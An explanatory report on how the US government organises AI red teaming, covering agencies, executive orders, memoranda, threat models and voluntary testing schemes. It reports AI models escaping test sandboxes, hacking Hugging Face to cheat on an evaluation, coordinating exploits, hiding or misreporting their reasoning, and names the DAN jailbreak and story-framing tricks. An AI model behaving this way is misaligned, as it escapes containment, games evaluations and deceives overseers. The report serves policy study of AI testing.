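# Government AI red teaming: proposals for federal programmes and how they are organised

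## What AI red teaming is and how the US government came to do it

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds it, to find ways of making the system fail or cause harm. The testers, known as a red team, try what a criminal, a foreign spy or a persistent amateur might try, and report what worked so that the weaknesses can be fixed before a real attacker exploits them. AI companies red team their own products, and governments also do red teaming with their own staff, through contractors or in joint exercises with the companies. In the United States, several federal bodies now have some role in it.

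*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, gives a short example. A chatbot will probably refuse to tell a user how to make a bomb, but it may give the instructions if the user asks for a story about somebody building one. A red team tries both requests and many others, and records which ones the chatbot fails to refuse.

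Refusals are one of a model's safeguards, a term that also covers the filters, monitoring and account bans that developers use to prevent misuse. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to act against its safeguards. GAO describes one called the "Do Anything Now" prompt, in which the user tells the model to play a character who has no safeguards. Experts told GAO that such attacks require no programming skill, only the ability to write a suitable prompt.

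A red team also needs a threat model, which is a written statement of who might attack, with what resources, for what purpose and by what method. The bomb story implies a single attacker with an ordinary account. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy of the model calls for quite different tests, because it can alter the model's internals to remove the safeguards instead of using prompts to get around them.

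Federal testing has concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The think tank CNAS (2023) justified the same focus by arguing that these models are likely to be the first to show new capabilities and new risks across many fields.

### Benchmarks, audits and security tests

A benchmark evaluation scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, with no attacker who adapts to its answers. GAO lists several, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models, though the questions can leak into a model's training data and spoil the result. They are limited for security purposes because they contain only what their designers thought of. The chatbot would get a perfect score on a benchmark that included the direct request for bomb instructions but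 left out the story. Official documents often use "evaluation" for both benchmarking and red teaming, so a government evaluation programme may involve a great deal of red teaming or none.

An audit compares what an organisation does with a standard or with its own promises. An auditor might ask whether a company ran a red team and acted on the findings. A red team doesn't need a standard, so if a model helps someone build a bomb, that is a finding even if no rule forbade it. A clean result doesn't prove much on its own. GAO's experts cautioned that red teaming may miss vulnerabilities, or may find some that nobody then manages to patch.

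AI red teaming is harder to distinguish from ordinary security testing. A penetration test looks for a way into a network or a piece of software. A full cyber red team imitates a particular adversary from start to finish, under agreed rules of engagement that set what the team may attack, by what means, for how long, and when it must stop. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of this older practice and should adopt its discipline. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage that precedes an engagement, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers target the weakest point, whether that is the model or the software around it.

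Sinha and colleagues concede that AI flaws are often harder to fix than software flaws. Programmers can often repair a software flaw with a small change to the code, but many AI flaws have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an image classifier, with little progress. A team that finds such a flaw can recommend little beyond extra layers of defence around the model. Opponents of the paper's view want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI because they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues have the stronger case when the model is part of a larger product, as most now are. Their case is weaker for questions such as whether a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, where the scarce skill is virology, and they advise cyber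 teams to bring in virologists for that.

### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red team units, and the Central Intelligence Agency created a "Red Cell". A US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Much of this work tested plans and shared beliefs rather than machines.

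Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s, specialists hired for similar jobs were called "tiger teams". Their successors also broke into buildings and deceived staff, because an intruder who gains physical access can do as much damage as one who attacks through software.

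When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few AI researchers without a military or security background had heard of red teaming. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies narrowed the practice when they adopted it. Companies mostly test a finished model for bad outputs, whereas the older practice also questioned whether the plan made sense and how the organisation might fail. Their own version covers everything from a product's conception to its retirement, which is so broad that an agency would struggle to commission it or tell when it was complete. But they are right that red teams should look beyond a model's answers, since even a model that refuses every dangerous request can be stolen.

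### The federal bodies involved

Responsibility in Washington is spread across agencies with very different trades.

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, writes guidelines for testing AI.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests the most advanced American and foreign models and serves as the industry's main point of contact, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026).
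- The TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, brings experts from several agencies into national-security testing of AI.
- The NSA, the military's signals-intelligence agency, has an AI Security Center that works on AI-enabled cyberattacks and on protecting AI systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their systems, including those that use AI.
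- The Energy Department's national laboratories contribute nuclear-weapons expertise and facilities that can handle classified tests.
- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promotes the use of AI across the armed forces and helps to test what they adopt.
- GAO attacks no systems itself, but reports to Congress on how agencies and companies handle AI.

### Early advice, 2021 and 2023

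The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress, recommended dedicated AI red teams in its 2021 final report. The report's opening chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, describes teams that attack an AI system to find ways to make it fail or do what its rules forbid. The commissioners were chiefly concerned with the government's own AI and with enemies who might deceive it or poison its data. They cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Because so few people could do the work, they suggested that the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider forming shared, government-wide pools of red teamers instead of leaving each project to find its own.

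Commercial chatbots had changed the problem by October 2023, when the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, published *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems*. The paper proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team that would catalogue incidents, record vulnerabilities, test and verify models, and help developers with methods such as red teaming. The team would sit in a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a non-profit laboratory that works under contract for a sponsoring agency. The Commerce Department would be the lead sponsor, with support from departments such as Defense or Energy. The committee reasoned that an FFRDC would let the government do open and classified work side by side, and let companies share proprietary information in a setting they trusted.

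The committee's precedent was the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had placed in an FFRDC in the 1980s and which had basic capabilities within several months. This is a good argument that such a team can be set up quickly, but it is less useful as a guide to the work, because a software emergency team can usually pass on a patch and many AI flaws have none. The Commerce Department gained a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, but the Biden administration put it inside NIST rather than in an FFRDC.

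### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave AI red teaming a legal definition: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order adds that the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often perform it. The flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential misuse, so a company could have met the definition by carefully checking a system for biased answers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that this definition is broader than the usual security meaning, because the testing need not involve an attack.

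Biden's order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for developers to red-team their models, other than AI that forms part of national security systems. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools and test facilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. The order's strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to give the government their red-team results. The term covered large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly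 on biological sequences.

The provision required companies to disclose test results but gave no federal team the right to test a model. Until NIST's guidance appeared, companies had to hand over the results of whatever tests they had chosen to run on a short list of dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

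In October 2024, the White House (2024) issued National Security Memorandum 25, which divided the government's own testing by subject and by whether it was classified.

| Risk | Lead under the 2024 memorandum | Kind of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse; autonomous behaviour | AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Unclassified and voluntary, before and after release |
| Offensive cyber operations | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Classified |
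| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration | Classified and unclassified |
| Chemical and biological threats involving secret information | Energy and Homeland Security, with the AI Safety Institute | A plan for classified tests, then a pilot project at Energy |

The division of work reflected what each body knew and was cleared to handle. A Commerce Department office can talk freely with companies, but it cannot design a convincing test for nuclear risks without restricted weapons data. The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to seek pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. Energy had to complete a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, and to test it both as delivered and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make it more capable. Testing modified models matters for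 red teaming because an attacker with access to a model's internals would make such modifications too. Every agency that ran or funded safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. Developers' participation remained voluntary, and agencies considering AI for their own national security work remained responsible for testing it themselves.

### Revocation, the Action Plan and the successor memorandum

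President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending the duty to report red-team results, but left the 2024 memorandum in place. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI. Its new tasks, as listed by the House Science Committee, include much of the institute's earlier work, such as unclassified evaluation of cyber, biological and chemical risks, with more emphasis on adversaries' AI systems.

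The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, contains scattered proposals on testing. The closest to red teaming is a "hackathon" in which the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and universities would recruit academic talent to probe AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses. DARPA would lead research on making models more resistant to attack and easier to understand and control. NIST and CAISI would publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI for their own missions, and CAISI would host meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. The plan also calls for civilian testbeds and a virtual proving ground at the Pentagon. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan also calls for CAISI to work with frontier developers on evaluating national-security risks, and encourages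 CISA to update its incident-response playbooks for AI.

Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put frontier-model evaluations at the top of the list and warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a Wilson Center review, found that as of August 27, 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Progress on another 33 could not be verified from public records. Model evaluation was among the more active areas. CAISI had published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The review found no public evidence of how agencies were using the results.

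In 2026, CAISI also made agreements with companies on "pre-deployment evaluations", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The same year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Michigan Public covered in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum does not divide testing by subject or mention the Commerce Department or CAISI, so CAISI's civilian role has to rest on other instruments, such as Lutnick's 2025 instructions. It also replaces the 30-day rule on sharing results with a looser instruction that agencies coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable". A classified annex, due within 90 days, may fill some of these gaps.

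The successor memorandum also includes red teaming, but for a different purpose. In it, the president told the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced American AI. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. The memorandum singles out the threat of malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The main concern has thus shifted since 2024 from what a user might do with a model to what an adversary might take from the company that built it. The memorandum also gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard testing methods for national-security AI to two White House officials. The methods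 will be published only "where appropriate".

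## Choosing what to test and when

A red-teaming programme first has to decide what to attack. Federal documents and outside proposals name five targets: a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its developer's computers and training process, the AI tools that government agencies use, and everyday harms to the public such as fraud and discrimination. What it means to say that a model passed depends on which of these was tested.

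### Five targets

| Target | What a bad result shows | What "it passed" means |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The model gives a particular attacker real help towards a serious harm | The testers could not get that help out of the model |
| Safeguards | The red team obtained help that the developer meant to block | A team with that much skill, time and access did not get through |
| Developer's systems and training | An intruder or insider could steal the model or secretly alter it | The team failed, or the company caught it; the model may still be dangerous |
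| Government's own AI tools | The tool leaks data, misleads staff or oversteps its permissions | The tool held up in that job, with those data and permissions |
| Everyday harms | The product injures ordinary users or treats some groups worse | Harm occurred less often than a limit that somebody chose |

How dangerous a capability is depends on who might use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point where a specified attacker could cause a specified harm. The ladder is what the attacker already has, such as money, skills, materials and access, and a model matters if it supplies missing rungs.

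A programme can reach opposite conclusions about whether models are dangerous depending on whether it tests written protocols or laboratory work. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage laboratory task. Models have improved since, so the laboratory result may no longer hold.

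A low capability score may also mean that the testers put in too little effort. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends that testers push performance as high as they can with better prompts, added software or further training. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should allow for the gap when they interpret the score.

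Safeguards matter most when the model has a capability worth blocking. Whether they hold in a test depends heavily on who attacks them, so NIST advises comparing the red team's expertise, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. If the team falls short, the organisers can compensate by giving it extra access or splitting a hard task into pieces. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a pass against people with ordinary accounts gives no assurance, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

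Tests of a model can miss tampering at the company that built it, because a model with a hidden backdoor could behave normally until someone supplied the trigger. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 IAPS paper by Banerjee and Aarne, proposes government-led exercises against developers' infrastructure and training to protect AI integrity, meaning that a system is free from secret or unauthorised changes.

Banerjee and Aarne report that over 60% of federal employees use AI daily, which makes the government's own tools a large target. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Defense Department do its own testing instead of relying on vendors. The department would red-team a system before deployment, then keep measuring how well it performs in particular missions and how well people work with it. Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence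 Problem Is Artificial* that testing for accuracy is not enough, because an AI tool with legitimate access to an agency's files could misuse that access while answering questions correctly.

Everyday harms get less attention in security documents. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from a non-profit that runs federal research centres, called for recurring red teaming to protect public services and listed identity theft and fraud among the dangers. NIST's draft covers sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. But CDT (2025), a digital-rights group, commented that the draft does nothing to help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. Testing for such harms means measuring how often they happen and to whom, because a good average can hide bad treatment of one group. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that most testing is still in English.

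### How many subjects to cover

Programmes also differ in breadth. The rescinded 2024 memorandum assigned tests for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks and for autonomous behaviour. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI fall in between, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to The Guardian's *US and Tech Firms Strike Deal to Review AI Models* (2026).

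It is unclear whether loss of human control is among the risks to test for. The 2023 order classed a model as potentially dangerous if it could evade oversight through deception. NIST's draft guide quotes that definition but covers misuse by people and leaves out accidents.

The case for a narrow remit rests on expertise, secrecy and speed. NIST acknowledges that developers may lack the specialists to assess chemical and biological threats, and that the relevant information may be closely guarded. A programme with one subject can hire the right specialists, clear them for secret work and start testing quickly. Cyber is the natural first choice because capabilities there are advancing fastest. CSIS cites a May 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

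Computers can also check much of the work in cyber tests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) is a benchmark of 430 tasks, each built from a software vulnerability and divided into three phases: analysing the flaw, demonstrating it and writing a working exploit. Its designers score each answer by how much it reduces the effort still needed for an unauthorised attack. For a subset of tasks, they also built environments that run the code. They found that current models were not sensitive enough to the difference between low-risk and high-risk requests.

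DualChem is a benchmark of chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm. It came out of a research agreement that the company Scale AI signed with CAISI in February 2025, and Scale published it twenty months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Chemists wrote 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them.

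In *Introducing DualChem*, Sehwag (2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best model about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on such tasks when working alone and about 48% with a model's help. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and less often as the benefit rose, but found no such pattern.

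The human participants already knew chemistry, so the gain does not show what a complete novice could do, and answering questions is very different from making something in a laboratory. A high rate of answers is not necessarily a failure, because refusing every ambiguous question would also turn away a graduate student who needs help with an experiment. The more worrying finding is that refusal was only weakly related to risk. This is a good reason for a red team to test chemistry, but DualChem does not include an attacker who rephrases a question after a refusal, so it cannot show how well the safeguards withstand repeated attempts.

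Each new subject also gives a programme another set of tests to keep replacing. Scale withholds the DualChem data to keep them out of training sets, and NIST likewise grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) describes in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. But even private tests become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer reveal much, while recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think most relevant to real risks.

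One argument for broad testing is that these models are general-purpose. A model with unremarkable hacking skills could still be unusually helpful in chemistry, and a threshold based on cyber skills would let it through. The relevant attackers also differ between domains. Researchers cited by CSIS argue that AI could aid nuclear proliferation most in states that already have scientists and industrial capacity, so a test built around a lone amateur would miss the most likely route.

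Risks in different subject areas also overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal evaluation of hacking skill had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A programme can hardly test advanced cyber capabilities responsibly without also watching for failures of control like this one.

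The need for expertise is a good reason not to have one team test everything, but it does not justify testing only one subject. The government can add most where it holds secret knowledge that companies lack, as it does for nuclear weapons and some chemical, biological and cyber threats. Each of those tests should routinely include control. Agencies that enforce civil-rights and consumer law are better placed than weapons specialists to test for discrimination and consumer fraud, which require different skills. However the work is divided, officials should publish the list of subjects. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, so outsiders cannot check what it omits.

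### Testing the system around the model

Majumdar and colleagues argued in July 2025 that AI red teaming looks only at models, a fault that a programme could have even if it covered every subject. In their view, much of what goes wrong arises when a model interacts with tools, users, other AI agents and the organisation that runs it, and testers see none of this when they question a model in isolation.

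One proposal is to test at two levels. Micro-level red teaming examines the limits of the model's abilities, its behaviour in unusual cases and the risks it carries before release. Macro-level red teaming examines the whole system through seven stages, each with its own questions.

- At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all.
- At the design stage, it looks for ways in which the parts could interact badly or users could come to rely on the system too much.
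- For data, it asks whether someone could poison the training material.
- During development, it checks for compromised outside code and weak control over changes to the model.
- At deployment, it tests whether the operators can withdraw a faulty update without the whole service failing.
- During maintenance, it asks whether anyone would notice a gradual decline.
- At retirement, it checks what happens to stored data and to the people who depended on the system.

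Findings at each level should guide work at the other. If a macro-level team learns that caseworkers paste confidential files into a chatbot, the model testers should try to extract those files. If the testers succeed, the agency should reconsider what information the chatbot may receive.

Majumdar and colleagues present an argument and a design but test neither. They admit that the scheme would be hard to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave unpredictably. The Hugging Face case does give their diagnosis some support. CSIS describes one timeline that begins weeks before the attack, when OpenAI accidentally gave impossible tasks to models in training. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt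 their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. Questioning a single model would have revealed nothing about the shared infrastructure or the decision to resume training.

A federal team could apply the development and deployment questions to frontier companies and leave the full set to agencies that buy or build AI for their own use, since those agencies control the system throughout its life.

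### When to test

Under NIST's draft, the developer writes threat profiles before training, using evidence from similar models already in use. The developer then tests capabilities during training, after training and again once the model is part of a product. Early tests leave time to strengthen security or change plans, but their results soon go out of date because the model is still changing.

Government tests are usually due by release, though Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* lists assessments both before and after release under CAISI's 2026 agreements. Testing close to release makes sense because the number of possible attackers jumps on release day, and the final safeguards may not exist until shortly before it. But a serious finding a week before launch is hard to act on, and NIST recommends considering another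 round of red teaming if the developer adds safeguards in response.

CSIS wants agencies that buy frontier systems to require reassessment after release whenever performance changes materially. A new tool, wider permissions or a jailbreak posted online can matter as much as new weights. A full exercise after every small update would be too much work for any team. NIST's advice on capability tests suggests a workable compromise, which is to start with automated tests that need few resources and move to more intensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Repeating the initial tests after each update would show when a full exercise was due.

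### Models that companies keep for themselves

Companies use many of their models internally before releasing them to customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, makes the strongest case for testing at that stage. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, a programme that waits for release would miss the most capable models.

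Executive Order 14409 only partly covers models that developers don't plan to release. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, meaning that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. But the order provides for government access during a period of up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and a model that won't be released has no date from which to set that period.

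An internal model threatens fewer people than a public one because criminals have no accounts and staff can switch it off. Tests at this stage can reasonably give less weight to public jailbreaks, but some risk remains, as Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spy could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against instructions on the company's own network, as OpenAI's models did.

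Mills's sources are anonymous and the report includes no test results, so it shows that well-placed people are alarmed but not how often or how badly control failed. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. A government team would need records of what a model did, because the model's own explanation might be misleading.

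Testing every internal model would also be impractical, because companies try out many experimental versions and a government test of each would slow research for little benefit. Testing could sensibly start when a company gives a model broad access to its code, its computers or the training of its successors. Officials would have to know when that happens. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, identifies fully automated AI research as a challenge the state still has to respond to. On the present evidence, a programme concerned with loss of control should cover internal models, whereas one concerned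 only with misuse by the public can reasonably wait for release.

### From a worry to a written threat model

An official's fear that "AI could help criminals attack hospitals" is too vague to test. NIST's guide recommends identifying the attacker, the chain of tasks leading to the harm, the tasks in which the model would help, and the harm itself. CSIS's list adds what the attacker already has and which bottleneck the model would remove. If hospital security staff tell the official that small gangs can obtain ransom software but often have nobody who can break into a network, the official can write a threat model like the following, in which the figures are illustrative.

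- **Attacker:** three criminals who want a ransom. They have ordinary computer skills and have never broken into a defended network.
- **Resources:** ten working days, paid accounts on the released model and free software. They have no inside help and no copy of the weights.
- **Target:** an isolated copy of a small hospital's network, with invented patient records.
- **Success criterion:** a team succeeds if it reads a marker file on the records server. Six teams use the model and six matched teams work without it. The programme reports serious help if at least five of the assisted teams succeed and at most one of the others does.
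- **Stopping rule:** a team stops when it reads the file or its ten days run out. The whole exercise stops if any activity leaves the copied network or the model starts taking steps that nobody requested.

The exercise includes unassisted teams because NIST asks for a measure of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to the tools attackers already have. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap that wide at most about once in 25 exercises. But twelve teams are too few to detect a modest effect, so a result showing no clear difference would rule out only a large one.

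Success by the assisted teams would show that the released product helps, but failure wouldn't show why they failed. Repeating the exercise with the safeguards switched off would help explain it. If the assisted teams then succeeded, the safeguards had probably stopped them the first time, and the hospital would depend on those safeguards continuing to work. If the teams still failed, the model probably lacked the capability, at least when used by people with that much skill and time.

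The copied network should also be no harder to attack than a real one, since NIST recommends that a stand-in task be at least as easy as the real harm. If the engineers built a better-defended network than most small hospitals have, twelve failures would prove very little about the model, because the extra defences could explain them.

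## Deciding whether developers must take part

Government testers can study a released model without its developer's help, as CAISI has done with models from Chinese companies. But testers need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, to examine its internal workings or to attack the company's own computers. A government can ask for that cooperation, make it a condition of selling to federal agencies, or require it by law. The United States has mostly relied on asking. The European Union places a legal duty on developers, and several bills in Congress would create one in the United States.

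### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets out the main voluntary scheme for frontier models. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. The process has five steps.

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
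2. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property apply.
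5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Under its final clause, the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model before the public does, and the government receives it before they do. Fortune (2026) reported that when Trump signed the order, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to such a group, which included large technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations.

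The order gives federal testers at most 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with others, which leaves developers a lot of room over timing. A company planning to give a new model to a group of banks on March 1, 2027 could give it to testers as early as January 30 or wait until February 26. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Craig McDonogh of Ethicore Advisors told the publication that Trump had been due to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

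Section 3 also does not specify which tests the agencies should run once they have access, or what happens if a model proves dangerous. If a federal red team used a model to break into a copy of a hospital network on the last day of the window, the company could release the model the next morning without breaching the order. The benchmark only determines which models qualify. Whether a red team then tests a qualifying model depends on what the agencies and the company arrange.

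The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer by Congress's policy analysts, identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. Major developers may decline to join, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problem. The order provides no new money, so the agencies have to do the work within their existing budgets. Companies that join may get closer help with security from defence and civilian agencies, but may also face more probing questions about their training data, model design and red-team results.

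### How voluntary the scheme is

The clause against licensing limits only section 3 of the order. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or change the government's other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model that showed advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. So a developer deciding whether to volunteer knows that officials can take stronger measures.

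By December 2026 some observers no longer considered the arrangement voluntary in practice. In their newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described a bill that would require government approval before release as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. Order 14409 doesn't require such approval, so if companies now seek it, they must be responding to other powers or to informal pressure. Informal pressure would be an awkward basis for a testing programme, because companies would bear the burdens of regulation without published criteria or a clear right of appeal, and the public couldn't tell which companies had taken part.

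There is still a good case for starting with a voluntary scheme. It needs no act of Congress, and the agencies met their 60-day deadline. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Officials can also change a voluntary scheme quickly when a test proves useless. Red teams benefit from willing participants, too. An engineer who wants the exercise to succeed will point out parts of the system that nobody has checked, whereas a company forced to take part may answer only the questions it has to.

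CAISI's testing agreements with individual companies are also voluntary. These arrangements work best for developers that already want outside testing, and the order gives the government no leverage over those that don't.

### The August framework and the September accord

The White House finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a White House official as saying that talks on next steps were under way. In September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, but the government could publish the terms of participation, such as how long testers get and what a company promises to do about their findings, without revealing any test questions. Until it does, nobody outside the scheme can check whether a company has met those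 terms.

A second voluntary instrument followed on September 29, 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks.

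- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

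The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino links the language on hacking to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord gives federal testers no role. An auditor hired under it could check whether a company's controls work as described without attacking the model, although the word "evaluator" could also cover a red team. The accord also creates no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to.

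Supporters can point to OpenAI, which halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that this put a lot of faith in self-policing, and that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can act on its own evidence, but outsiders learned of the concerns because the company acted on them. They might not learn of a case where a company saw similar evidence and went ahead.

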